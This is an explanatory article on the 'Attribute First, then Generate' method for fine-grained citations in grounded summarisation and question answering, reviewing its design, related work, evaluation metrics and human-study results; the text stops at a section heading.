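# "Attribute First, then Generate" by Ido Dagan and colleagues

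## What it means to cite the exact source passage for each sentence

"Attribute First, then Generate" is a method for getting a language model to cite its sources precisely. The model first copies out the passages it will use, then builds each sentence from a few of them, and those passages serve as the sentence's citations. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) presented the method in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Aviv Slobodkin and Eran Hirsch contributed equally. Their co-authors were Arie Cattan and Ido Dagan, the last author, both of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and Tal Schuster of Google Research.

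The method is for grounded generation, writing text whose content should come from given source documents. A user may supply the documents, or a search system may retrieve them. The paper covers two such tasks. In multi-document summarization, the model reads several documents on the same event and writes one summary. In long-form question answering, it reads a question and some retrieved documents and writes an answer of several sentences. In both tasks, models sometimes write things that the documents do not support, so a careful reader has to check. Attribution is the source text that a system offers as support for what it wrote, and it is meant to make this checking feasible.

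How much work a citation saves the reader depends on what it points to. According to Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) in *SEMQA*, a reader checking an answer that paraphrases its sources has to break the answer into separate statements, go through the sources, locate the relevant pieces and compare them. A citation to a whole document helps only with choosing which source to open. A reader may find support for a true sentence in the first paragraph, but has to read the whole article to conclude that it does *not* support a sentence. Coarse citations therefore slow the reader down most on the errors that checking is supposed to catch. Knowing which of ten articles to open is still worth something, so *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) seems too strong in calling document-level attribution "not useful for humans", but most of the work remains.

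### The task

The input is a set of documents $\mathcal{D}$. The output is a text $y$ made of sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, together with attribution sets $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, one per sentence. Each $C_i$ holds one or more citations, and each citation points to a span: an exact stretch of text in $\mathcal{D}$, possibly with gaps in it. (The paper uses "highlight" for the same thing.) The union of the spans in $C_i$ must support every piece of information in $s_i$, and the spans must be as short as that allows. Slobodkin and colleagues put this in words. As a formula it would be

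$$C_i^{*} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{h \in C} |h| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigcup_{h \in C} h \ \text{ supports } \ s_i,$$

where $|h|$ is the length of span $h$. This is local attribution. The formula describes a target, and the method does not actually solve the minimisation.

A sentence can combine a fact from one article with a fact from another, in which case only the union of the two spans supports the whole sentence.

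Attribution can be coarse or fine in two ways. Output granularity is how much of the generated text one attribution covers, such as the whole response, a sentence or a phrase. Input granularity is how much of the source text, which is the model's input, the attribution points to. "Attribute First, then Generate" attributes each output sentence to specific parts of source sentences. Later work also attributes parts of output sentences.

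The shorter the citations are, the harder it is for them to cover everything in a sentence. Citing every document for every sentence gives the highest possible coverage, but readers still have to search the documents for the relevant passages. If each span is trimmed to a few words, some spans will eventually omit a name or date that the sentence relies on.

Not everyone thinks citations should be minimal. Slobodkin and colleagues mainly compare their method with ALCE, in which a model writes its text and inserts citations in one pass. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), who introduced ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, penalise irrelevant citations but deliberately do not require a minimal set, because human writers often cite redundantly and readers may want several sources for a piece of medical advice. Whether a minimal set is enough depends on what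 the reader doubts. Local attribution addresses doubt about whether the model stuck to its documents, and one good span is enough for that. A reader who doubts the source itself would benefit from a second, independent source, which a minimal set omits.

### An example: hotels in Hawaii

In one news summary, the method produced a sentence that states that Hawaii's tourism industry is worth $14 billion and that hotels and resorts are "offering special packages to attract same-sex couples". The support for this sentence comes from a single news article.

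If the citation points to the article, the reader can find the figure quickly by searching for it. The other half of the sentence is harder to check. The relevant passage uses the words "LGBT" and "civil unions", so a search for "same-sex" would miss it and the reader would have to read the article.

If the citation points to the whole paragraph, which is about a hundred words long, the reader gets all the relevant text but also irrelevant material, such as a remark about firms in the marriage business. The reader still has to work out which parts support the sentence.

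The supporting text is four short pieces, under thirty words in all: the sentence with the tourism figure, "Honolulu-based hotel chain Aqua Hospitality", "It already offers LGBT travel deals", and "Bigger beachfront resorts are also getting in on the action". A reader who compares these with the model's sentence can see that the model has stretched its source a little. In the article, the travel deals belong to one named hotel chain. The resorts are merely "getting in on the action", which the article goes on to illustrate with on-site marriage licences and an advertising campaign, not packages. A reader given only the article's title would probably have missed this.

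Spans can also be hard to interpret out of context. "It already offers" is unclear without the previous sentence, which names the chain, and a reader who sees only the span may miss surrounding text that changes its meaning. Highlighting the span inside the document addresses both problems, and the annotators in the paper's human evaluation saw the citations that way.

### What counts as support

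Whether the Hawaii sentence passes depends on the rule for judging it. The usual rule is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). A sentence $s$ is attributable to a source text $P$ if a generic hearer would agree to the statement "According to $P$, $s$". The hearer interprets $s$ in its context, so "he was 25 years old" might mean "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". AIS does not test whether a sentence is true, so one that faithfully repeats a false article passes. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures.

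*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a score for longer texts. Human judges give each sentence 1 if it is fully supported and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average. Slobodkin and colleagues use this score. Their annotators could choose "partial support", but it counts as 0, so if a judge thought the Hawaii sentence slightly overstated its source, it would score the same as a completely invented sentence. More oddly, a citation that both supports and refutes its sentence counts as 1, a rule the paper takes from *RARR*.

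AutoAIS estimates the same share without human judges, using a model to predict whether the sentence follows from the cited text, a task known as natural language inference. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) traces that task in part to a 2005 paper by Dagan and colleagues. Versions of AutoAIS combine evidence differently, which matters for short spans. *RARR* scores the sentence against each piece of evidence separately and keeps the highest score, $\max_{e} \mathrm{NLI}(e, s)$. ALCE joins all the cited passages and checks the sentence against them once, $\phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i), s_i)$. Only the joined version fits a definition built on the union of spans, because a sentence that combines facts from two articles would fail the *RARR* version even with perfect citations.

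Slobodkin and colleagues compared their inference model's scores with their annotators' judgments and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.52. That is good enough for comparing systems, but the scores are weak evidence about any single sentence. The researchers report the length of the cited text separately because neither AIS nor AutoAIS rewards brevity.

### Earlier systems, and the claim to be first

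Google's dialogue model LaMDA gave readers a web address for the response as a whole, so its citations were coarse in both the source they pointed to and the text they supported, even though *LaMDA* (2022) defines groundedness by whether a reader can check claims against a known source. DeepMind's GopherCite cited the source more precisely. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to follow its answer with a verbatim quote, and constrained its output so that the quote had to match the document exactly. The quote was still attached to the entire answer, which hardly matters when the answer is "A Great Dane dog" but matters a good deal when it is a paragraph.

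ALCE puts citations after every sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues describe these citations as pointing to entire documents, which is true of their own rerun of the method but not of the original benchmark. Gao and colleagues had split the sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can verify those more easily, and allowed at most three citations per sentence. ALCE cites whatever unit of text it is given, so some of the contrast between spans and "whole documents" comes from Slobodkin and colleagues' choice to give it whole documents.

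SEMQA answers consist of copied spans joined by freely written connecting words. In the sentence saying that Bing Crosby released "I'll Be Home for Christmas" in 1943, the song title, the singer and the year each have their own citation, which is more precise than one set of citations for the whole sentence. Because the facts must stay in the source's words, this method suits a list of dates better than a summary that has to condense three articles.

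The most similar work, *Proposition-Level Clustering for Multi-Document Summarization* (Ernst, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021), came from Dagan's own group. Its method extracts single-fact statements from the documents, groups those that paraphrase each other, and writes one summary sentence per group. The paper presents each group as evidence for its sentence, and crowdworkers found that, on average, 89% of a group's statements supported the sentence on one benchmark and 84% on another. The summaries read as bullet lists of single facts. The evidence is also longer than it needs to be, because each group contains several statements with roughly the same meaning (3.4 or 4.8 on average, depending on the benchmark).

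Slobodkin and colleagues write that their work is "the first to propose localized attributions", and say in their conclusion that, to their knowledge, nobody had provided such fine attributions on both sides before. These claims are too broad as worded. In their related-work section, they describe SEMQA as fine-grained on both sides by design, and Schuster is an author of both papers. Ernst and colleagues had also linked individual sentences to source passages shorter than a sentence.

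*WebGPT*, which the paper does not cite, is also awkward for the claim. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to browse the web, save short extracts, and then compose an answer with bracketed references to them. The model therefore selected its sources before writing, three years before "Attribute First, then Generate". But it saw all its extracts at once while composing, and nothing tied a given sentence to a given extract. In one sample answer in *WebGPT*, three of the six sentences have no citation, and three of the five extracts are not cited.

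However, none of these earlier systems combined free rewriting, sentences that merge several facts, a citation set for every sentence, and an explicit demand that the cited text be short. Citing anything smaller than a paragraph also remained unusual. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, found up to February 2025. Of these, 43% cite documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% individual tokens (words or parts of words), although citation at the finer levels was growing faster.

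### Before, during or after the writing

A system can also choose its evidence at different moments. ALCE does it during the writing, with the bracketed numbers coming out along with the sentences. GopherCite also works in a single pass, but Menick and colleagues write out the probabilities, and the order inside the pass is revealing:

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c),$$

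with $q$ the question and $c$ the retrieved documents. The answer is complete before the quote begins, so the model is looking for a quote to fit something it has already written. Menick and colleagues are open about the consequence: their method makes no attempt to guarantee that the quote reflects the reason the model gave that answer.

*RARR* adds citations after a model has finished writing. It generates questions about the text, searches the web, picks out four-sentence snippets, and edits the text where a snippet disagrees with it. This works with any model, without changes to the model itself. Slobodkin and colleagues consider finding the support difficult, because any combination of snippets from anywhere in the sources could support a sentence. If the model wrote the sentence from memory, there may be no support to find. In their ALCE experiments, Gao and colleagues got much worse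 citations when a model answered without documents and cited afterwards.

Selecting before writing swaps the two factors:

$$P(\text{evidence} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{evidence}, q, c).$$

The two factorisations are mathematically equivalent, but they lead to different systems in practice because the model in "Attribute First, then Generate" selects its evidence before it writes the sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues have the model select spans, group them into a plan, and rewrite each group as a sentence.

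There is no settled name for selecting source passages before writing. Schreieder and colleagues classify methods mainly by when the documents are obtained. A method is "post-retrieval" if a search comes before the writing, "post-generation" if it comes after, and "in-context" if the user supplies the documents. Their "in-generation" means that the model *searches* while it writes, which is easy to misread as citing while it writes. By these definitions, "Attribute First, then Generate" is post-retrieval or in-context, depending on whether a search or the user supplied the documents, and the selection step does not affect the label.

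Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, also sort methods by when the citing happens, but they use only two classes, during the writing and after it. They ran nearly all their methods on the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that citing afterwards usually recovered more of the correct sources. With the most elaborate methods on the ALCE data, citing afterwards recovered 75% of them, against 37% for citing during the writing. The trade-off was sharper on FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, where citing during the writing reached 94% on their correctness score but recovered only 27% of the correct sources, while citing afterwards reached 75% on correctness and recovered 74% of the sources.

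## How selecting passages before writing produces the citations

In "Attribute First, then Generate", a program records which of the selected passages it gives the model for each sentence. Those passages become the sentence's citations, so the model never picks a citation for a finished sentence.

### The three steps

Content selection turns the documents into a list of spans, $\mathcal{D} \rightarrow h_1, \ldots, h_m$. The model is prompted to copy the important passages word for word. For a summary, the spans should total about 200 words and never more than 900. For an answer, the model also gets the question and must select the fewest spans that answer it, totaling about 100 words and never more than 200. Models sometimes misquote, so a program searches the documents for each span by string matching and drops any it cannot find. This keeps invented quotations out of the citations, but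 it can also lose the information in a miscopied span.

Slobodkin and colleagues put worked examples in their prompts for the model to imitate. One goes through all three steps using news articles about Colombia. In the first article, the United States warns its citizens of possible "terrorist activity" there in the coming week, as the rebel group FARC marks the anniversary of a commander's death. In the second, the Colombian government offers to meet the rebels in the hope of freeing hostages. The spans selected from the first article include "The United States on Wednesday warned US citizens" and "mark the one-year anniversary of the death of one of their commanders". Those from the second include "Colombia's hardline government said" and "is willing to meet with members of the country's main leftist rebel group".

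The next step is sentence planning. The program marks and numbers the chosen spans inside the documents, and cuts off each document after its last span. The model then returns an ordered list of groups of spans, $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, one for each sentence to be written. In the Colombia example, spans 1, 2 and 5 form one group and spans 7 and 8 another. Summaries need at least seven groups, with no more than five or six spans in each, and answers need at least two groups.

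Fusion then takes one model call per sentence. For each call, the program marks only the current group's spans and adds the sentences written so far. The model is supposed to write the next sentence $s_{i+1}$ by maximising

$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i}, C_{i+1}),$$

where $s_{1:i}$ are the earlier sentences and $C_{i+1}$ is the current group. (In practice the prompted model samples its words at a low temperature, which only approximates the maximum.) The earlier sentences help the new one to fit in. When Slobodkin and colleagues left them out, an answer about the Ohio River gave the river's length in two consecutive sentences.

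In the Colombia example, spans 7 and 8 become a sentence in which "Colombia's strict government agreed to meet" the rebels. The next sentence draws on the first article. It begins "Following the one-year anniversary of the death" of a rebel commander, and goes on to the American warning. (The planning example lists these two groups in the opposite order, although its prompt asks for the order of writing.)

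### Variants

The prompted versions use Gemini Pro, a Google model, as it stood in December 2023, with one to four worked examples per prompt.

One version of the method merges planning and writing into a single model call. Slobodkin and colleagues call it the chain-of-thought version, after the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps. For each sentence, the model lists the spans it will combine, then drafts the sentence from them. At the end, it rewrites the whole text to smooth the sentences. The program links each final sentence to the spans that the model listed for its draft.

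The chain-of-thought version, which was used in the human evaluation, ties sentences to spans more loosely than the step-by-step version. All the selected spans are marked while the model drafts each sentence, and the model can change a sentence in the final pass without changing the list of spans. In the summaries, 1.5% of the sentences from the chain-of-thought version had no citation, compared with none from the step-by-step version.

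Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model separately for each step. This model, PRIMERA, has 447 million parameters and was built for multi-document summarization. During selection and planning, a program blocks any token that would produce a word sequence absent from the documents by setting the token's score to minus infinity. PRIMERA therefore has to copy the source wording, whereas the prompted version relies on a search afterwards. Other rules require at least 30 spans for a summary and allow at most two per group, so using every span would take at least fifteen sentences, which is a lot for a news summary. A "joint" variant merges selection and planning, with PRIMERA reading the documents and directly outputting ordered groups of spans.

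Training requires examples of good selections and plans, which people don't normally write down when they summarise. Slobodkin and colleagues reconstructed them from finished texts, using datasets that align parts of a summary with the source spans that express the same information. The aligned source spans became the targets for content selection. For the plan, the researchers grouped spans aligned with the same summary sentence and put the groups in the order of the sentences. Each summary sentence was the target for fusing its group. The 475 training examples for summaries used automatic alignments. The 393 for answers came from answers written by language models, with citations that people had already checked. The researchers kept only useful answers in which every statement was fully supported.

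The training data for selecting first thus came from texts that people or models had already written. The source spans aligned with a sentence may not cover everything in it. In the sample that Slobodkin and colleagues give for PRIMERA's fusion step, Senator Cory Booker says in the output that he "has ordered his staff to release a Kavanaugh email". In the marked spans, Booker vows to disclose emails and releases them, but neither the spans nor the text around them mentions any staff. A model trained on pairs like this would learn to add details that are not in the spans.

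### Do the spans determine the sentence?

Slobodkin and colleagues argue that the selected spans dictate the writing and so "de facto serve as attributions", which yields citations without a separate step. In their reasoning, the spans determine the sentence, so they are its source and therefore support it, but each of these steps can fail.

The formula for fusion conditions only on the current group and the earlier sentences. The actual prompt also contains the documents around the spans, so a fuller version would be

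$$p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i}, C_{i+1}, \mathcal{D}'),$$

where $\mathcal{D}'$ is the text of the documents that remains in the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, including whatever facts they store from training. The prompt tells the model to cover "all and only" the marked spans, but nothing enforces this.

Keeping the surrounding text helps the model interpret the selected spans. For example, the model needs the rest of the article's sentence to identify the group in the span about "one of their commanders" as FARC. But the surrounding text also contains facts that no citation covers, and the human evaluation found sentences that went beyond their spans, often with details from nearby text.

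Facts that a model recalls from training are harder to spot. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, the value had come from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about as often as claims that came from the passages.

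These figures come from ordinary question answering with ALCE's prompts, on models of at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't transfer directly to fusion. They also depend on the set-up. On one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Models probably rely less on memory in fusion, because the prompt points them to a handful of spans. The same test would be easy to run on fusion by changing "$14 billion" in the Hawaii article to "$11 billion" and checking which figure the model writes.

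### Causing a sentence and supporting it

A source can support a sentence without having caused the model to write it. *Corroborative* attribution identifies sources that support a statement, while *contributive* attribution, as *ContextCite* (2024) defines it, identifies the sources that cause a model to generate it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. AIS is a corroborative measure, so a high AIS score can't show that the spans determined the sentences.

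Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a supporting document and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and they call this post-rationalization.

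Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, by pasting short phrases it had cited into other documents and asking the same questions again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. This is evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It does not show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the abstract of their paper reads that way.

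The rate also varies widely between set-ups. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 3% on a dataset of web text. A control without the planted words showed that another measurement was misleading. Passages that the model had already cited for another sentence seemed to attract citations 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words, but they did so 100% of the time without them.

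In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal activations between runs in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a relevant document and runs in which it had an irrelevant one. Citing relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, but its findings also fit the view that citing is a process that runs alongside answering.

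At least in its step-by-step version, "Attribute First, then Generate" avoids this problem because the model does not choose citations after it has written a sentence. Abbas and colleagues list it among methods that optimise support, which they think does not show where a claim came from. Their classification fairly describes how Slobodkin and colleagues evaluated the method, but it undersells the design, which changes the text the model is given when it writes.

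However, rationalization could happen earlier, when the model selects passages. A model that can already answer the question from memory may select the spans that agree with its answer and skip an article that contradicts it. The citations would then support every sentence, but the reader would not know about the contradicting article.

Another weakness of the chain-of-thought version is that its citations depend on the model's own account of which spans it is combining. Models did poorly at a related task in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven frontier models quiz questions with a suggested answer from the user and asked them to name any information they had relied on. The study counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in four tries without it. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.50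 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Nine of the eleven disclosed influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also claimed to have relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. I expect the chain-of-thought version to do better, because naming spans before drafting is easier than reconstructing an influence afterwards, but the program has no independent record to check the model's list against.

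Such a removal test would give odd results for multi-document summaries, even if the method worked perfectly. Articles on the same event often report the same fact. If a researcher deletes the span that the model used in one article, the model may write the same sentence from another article. The test would then count the deleted span as non-influential, although the model had used it and it fully supported the sentence.

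The Colombia example, one of those the model is supposed to imitate, shows the opposite failure, in which the selected spans clearly shaped the sentences but do not support them. One sentence says the government "agreed to meet" the rebels. The article says only that it was "willing to meet" them, and adds that the rebels must first accept a prisoner swap. The other sentence places the American warning after the anniversary, but in the article the warning comes first and the anniversary is in the coming week. This mistake is easy to make because the selected spans leave out the words that connect the two events.

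The step-by-step version guarantees that every sentence has a citation, that the cited words occur in the documents, and that they were marked in the prompt before the model wrote the sentence. People still have to measure whether those words support the sentence.

### What it costs

The method needs several model calls where ALCE needs one. Slobodkin and colleagues measured the average time per text for the prompted versions, in seconds:

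| | Summaries | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content selection | 33.1 | 6.3 |
| Sentence planning | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Fusion | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| **Total, step by step** | **43.9** | **17.8** |
| Planning and writing in one call | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| **Total, chain-of-thought (with selection)** | **50.2** | **9.6** |
| ALCE | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Direct generation without citations | 7.0 | 6.1 |

The chain-of-thought version takes more than five times as long as ALCE for summaries, but less than one and a half times as long for answers. Most of this difference comes from content selection, where the model copies out an average of 551 tokens for a summary and 142 for an answer. On summaries, the chain-of-thought version is slower than the separate steps even though it makes fewer calls, probably because it writes each sentence twice.

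The step-by-step version also processes more text. Its three steps take in about 30,300 tokens for a summary, roughly four times as many as ALCE, because fusion resends much of the same material for each sentence. The times in the table come from a 2023 model accessed through an online service. A current model would give different times, but the method would still require the extra reading and copying.

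Errors can also pass from one step to the next. Slobodkin and colleagues expect the later steps to filter out irrelevant spans, but their chain-of-thought prompt requires the model to include all of them. Missing an important fact during content selection is worse, because the later steps don't instruct the model to look for it. The model may still pick it up from the surrounding text during fusion, which improves the summary but leaves the citation incomplete.

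## What the experiments show about checking time, support and fluency

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on 65 sets of news articles to summarise, with about three articles per set, and on 45 questions with retrieved documents. They scored every version automatically, but people judged only ALCE and the chain-of-thought version. They chose the chain-of-thought version for its balance of text quality and support. It beat the step-by-step version on both when answering questions. When summarising, its wording was closer to the reference summaries than the step-by-step version's, but its citations supported fewer sentences.

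Six crowdworkers who had passed a trial round evaluated the texts. They first rated each text for fluency on a five-point scale, and rated answers for helpfulness too. Then they judged whether each sentence's citations fully supported it, counting partial support as none. Three workers judged the same 101 sentences, and their agreement was 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is low, but kappa tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one category, and here most sentences had full support. If the sample resembled the full results in that respect, any two workers agreed on roughly 86% of the sentences.

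In the table, ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text's wording reappears in the same order. A dash marks a figure the study did not collect.

| | Summaries: ALCE | Summaries: step by step | Summaries: chain-of-thought | Answers: ALCE | Answers: step by step | Answers: chain-of-thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking time (seconds) | 47 | – | 22 | 59 | – | 35 |
| AIS, human judges (%) | 89.3 | – | 79.9 | 87.6 | – | 94.4 |
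| AutoAIS (%) | 88.7 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 49.8 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| Cited tokens per sentence | 843.6 | 92.7 | 75.3 | 2,153.3 | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| Sentences without a citation (%) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.7 | – | 4.9 | 4.9 | – | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | – | – | – | 4.7 | – | 4.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 20.3 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 38.6 |

### Checking time

Checking took 53% less time for summaries and 41% less for answers. Slobodkin and colleagues write in their introduction that the method cuts fact-checking effort "by over 50%", which is true only of summaries. The "almost 50%" in their conclusion fairly describes the average. They also claim that the citations are 45 times shorter, which is true only of answers. Citations for summaries are 11 times shorter.

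Both ratios depend on letting ALCE cite whole documents. The original benchmark limits citations to three short passages per sentence, or roughly 400 tokens, and the method's citations for answers would be about eight times shorter than that. Slobodkin and colleagues did not measure checking time under that limit.

It is also unclear whether the reported times are per text or per sentence. The caption describes the time an annotator took to verify whether "a text" is fully supported, which *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) takes to mean the entire response. The pay suggests the times are per sentence. Workers earned $2 for each ALCE text and $1 for each of the others, at a target rate of about $12 an hour, so Slobodkin and colleagues expected the jobs to take ten and five minutes respectively. A worker who finished an ALCE summary in 47 seconds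 would have earned about $150 an hour. At 47 seconds per sentence, a seven-sentence summary takes five and a half minutes, which leaves time to read the text and rate its fluency. The same calculation for the chain-of-thought version gives just over two and a half minutes of the expected five.

On that reading, the method saves about three minutes on a fully checked summary. A reader who checks only one sentence loses time, because the chain-of-thought version takes 41 seconds longer than ALCE to write the summary and saves only 25 seconds of checking per sentence.

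ALCE's answers cite around 1,600 words per sentence, and hardly anyone reads that much in the 59 seconds the workers took. They must have skimmed, searched for keywords or remembered the documents from earlier sentences. A more careful reader would need longer with ALCE, so the true saving could be larger than the study found. The workers may also have missed things with either system, but the study had no answer key to check them against, because the AIS scores are the workers' own judgments.

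Later experiments did have one. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer:

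| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |

People given the paragraphs took 28% less time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. This is the best evidence that shorter supporting text can speed up checking without making it much less accurate. People given the explanations saved more time but accepted far too many wrong answers. When answers summarised or listed several points, people with the full article did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant either. Sentences in a news summary are more like those answers than like simple ones, such as where a study took place.

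Highlighted evidence has had more mixed results. In *HoT* (2025), a model marks the facts from the question that it uses in its reasoning. The highlights cut users' checking time by nearly 25%, to 47 seconds. With them, users judged 84% of the correct answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones, barely better than guessing. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that points users to evidence on a web page. Among its 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and they caught 70% of wrong answers, up from 60%. But average checking time fell only from 73 to 67 seconds, and it stayed at 70 seconds when the evidence was text. These tasks differ a lot from checking a summary against news articles, but the results show that speed and accuracy don't always improve together.

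Some readers will not use precise evidence even when they have it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with answers to scholarly questions. They trusted the answers less when the interface matched claims to evidence than when it gave ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made the evidence harder to use. Slobodkin and colleagues paid their workers to check every sentence, so the reduction in checking time they found applies to people who have already decided to check.

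Checking time depends on more than the length of the citation. Worledge and colleagues measured how long 31 annotators took to decide whether citations covered a sentence, with the relevant quotes highlighted in the sources. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each time by the same annotator's average on sentences built from direct quotations. Paraphrasing the quotations raised checking time by over 40%. The slowest sentences to check took three times as long as the quoted ones. They came from GPT-4 answers to which another system had added citations afterwards, and had the most citations per sentence, 3.1 against 1.2. Times rose even among sentences whose citations fully supported them, so bad citations only partly explain the increase.

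"Attribute First, then Generate" therefore saves readers time by shortening the evidence they have to check, but loses some of that saving by rewording the evidence. In the Hawaii example, the reader still has to work out whether "getting in on the action" means offering special packages. A system that quoted its sources would spare the reader that step, but annotators rated the quoted texts less fluent and less useful than the more freely worded ones.

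### Support

The share of sentences without full support nearly doubled for summaries, from 10.7% to 20.1%, and fell by more than half for answers, from 12.4% to 5.6%. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the method has "little impact on the attribution accuracy", which is hard to accept for summaries.

The loss is also the more certain of the two results. The answers rarely exceed three sentences, so the comparison on 45 questions rests on about 135 sentences per system, and a difference of 6.8 points is at most about two standard errors. With seven sentences per summary, the difference for summaries is about four. (Both figures treat sentences as independent, which makes them somewhat too generous.)

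ALCE had an easier test, though, because an 844-token citation has far more room for the supporting text than a 75-token one. Slobodkin and colleagues respond to the loss by arguing that readers can always fall back on the full document when the spans are not enough. They found partial support for around 42% of the 109 sentences that the workers had marked as unsupported. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or an adjacent one. In one case, the model's sentence names Obama, but the cited span has only "the president". A reader who could see the span in its article would quickly work out who was meant.

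This reply covers fewer than half of the failures. The other 58%, about 63 sentences, did not get even partial support from their spans. Slobodkin and colleagues do not report whether the rest of the documents supports those sentences. They also point out that extending each span to its full sentence raises AutoAIS, but for the chain-of-thought summaries it rises only from 72.8 to 75.0, so most of the missing support must lie outside the extended spans, if it exists. The extension matters much more for the trained PRIMERA models, whose spans are often fragments. In the joint variant, it raises the score for summaries from 48.9 to 83.9.

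The study did not measure the time readers spend searching the documents when a sentence lacks full support. If each such sentence added the time of an ALCE check, the average checking time would rise from 22 seconds to about 31 for summaries and from 35 to about 38 for answers. The method would still save about a third of the time on both tasks. The added time could be longer, since a reader looking for support that isn't there has to go through everything.

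In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), Alt, Hirsch and colleagues from Dagan's group had five computer science students check 100 claims. When a language model had picked a fixed set of evidence sentences, the students could not decide on 23% of the claims. When they could read down a ranked list of all the candidate sentences and stop whenever they liked, they were undecided on only 5%. They also read less, an average of 2.5 sentences per claim rather than 3.9. The study is small, but it suggests that showing the best span first and letting the reader ask for the next one is a better fallback than showing the whole document.

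### Why the automatic score for ALCE's answers is so low

The automatic and human scores mostly agree to within about seven points. The exception is ALCE on answers, which scored 49.8 on AutoAIS but 87.6 in the human evaluation. On the automatic scores alone, the new method appears to beat ALCE by 40 points.

Missing citations probably account for about half of this gap. In ALCE's answers, 26.9% of the sentences have no citation. If the workers had scored those sentences as unsupported, ALCE could not have scored above 73.1, so the workers seem to have judged only the sentences with citations. If AutoAIS counts uncited sentences as failures, leaving them out raises ALCE's score from 49.8 to about 68.

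The length of the documents may explain much of the rest. AutoAIS relies on an inference model called TRUE, which can take only a limited amount of text. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge on the same question set because the documents were too long for TRUE. If the input is cut off before the supporting passage, TRUE cannot find it. This fits the results for summaries, where ALCE's citations are less than half as long and the two scores are almost identical.

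The problem remains even when the documents fit in the judge's input. Wan and colleagues ran ALCE with GPT-4o generating the text, and it scored 55.4 on a measure that combines support with the relevance of each citation. In that run, 40% of the sentences had no citation, which alone would lower the score.

The human comparison, 94.4 against 87.6, is therefore much more reliable than the automatic one, but it probably overstates ALCE's score because it ignores the uncited sentences. Counting them as unsupported would lower ALCE's score to about 64. That is too low if some of them needed no citation, so the right figure lies somewhere in between. For summaries, where few sentences lack citations, the same correction narrows ALCE's lead only from 9.4 points to about 7.6.

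### Citing afterwards instead

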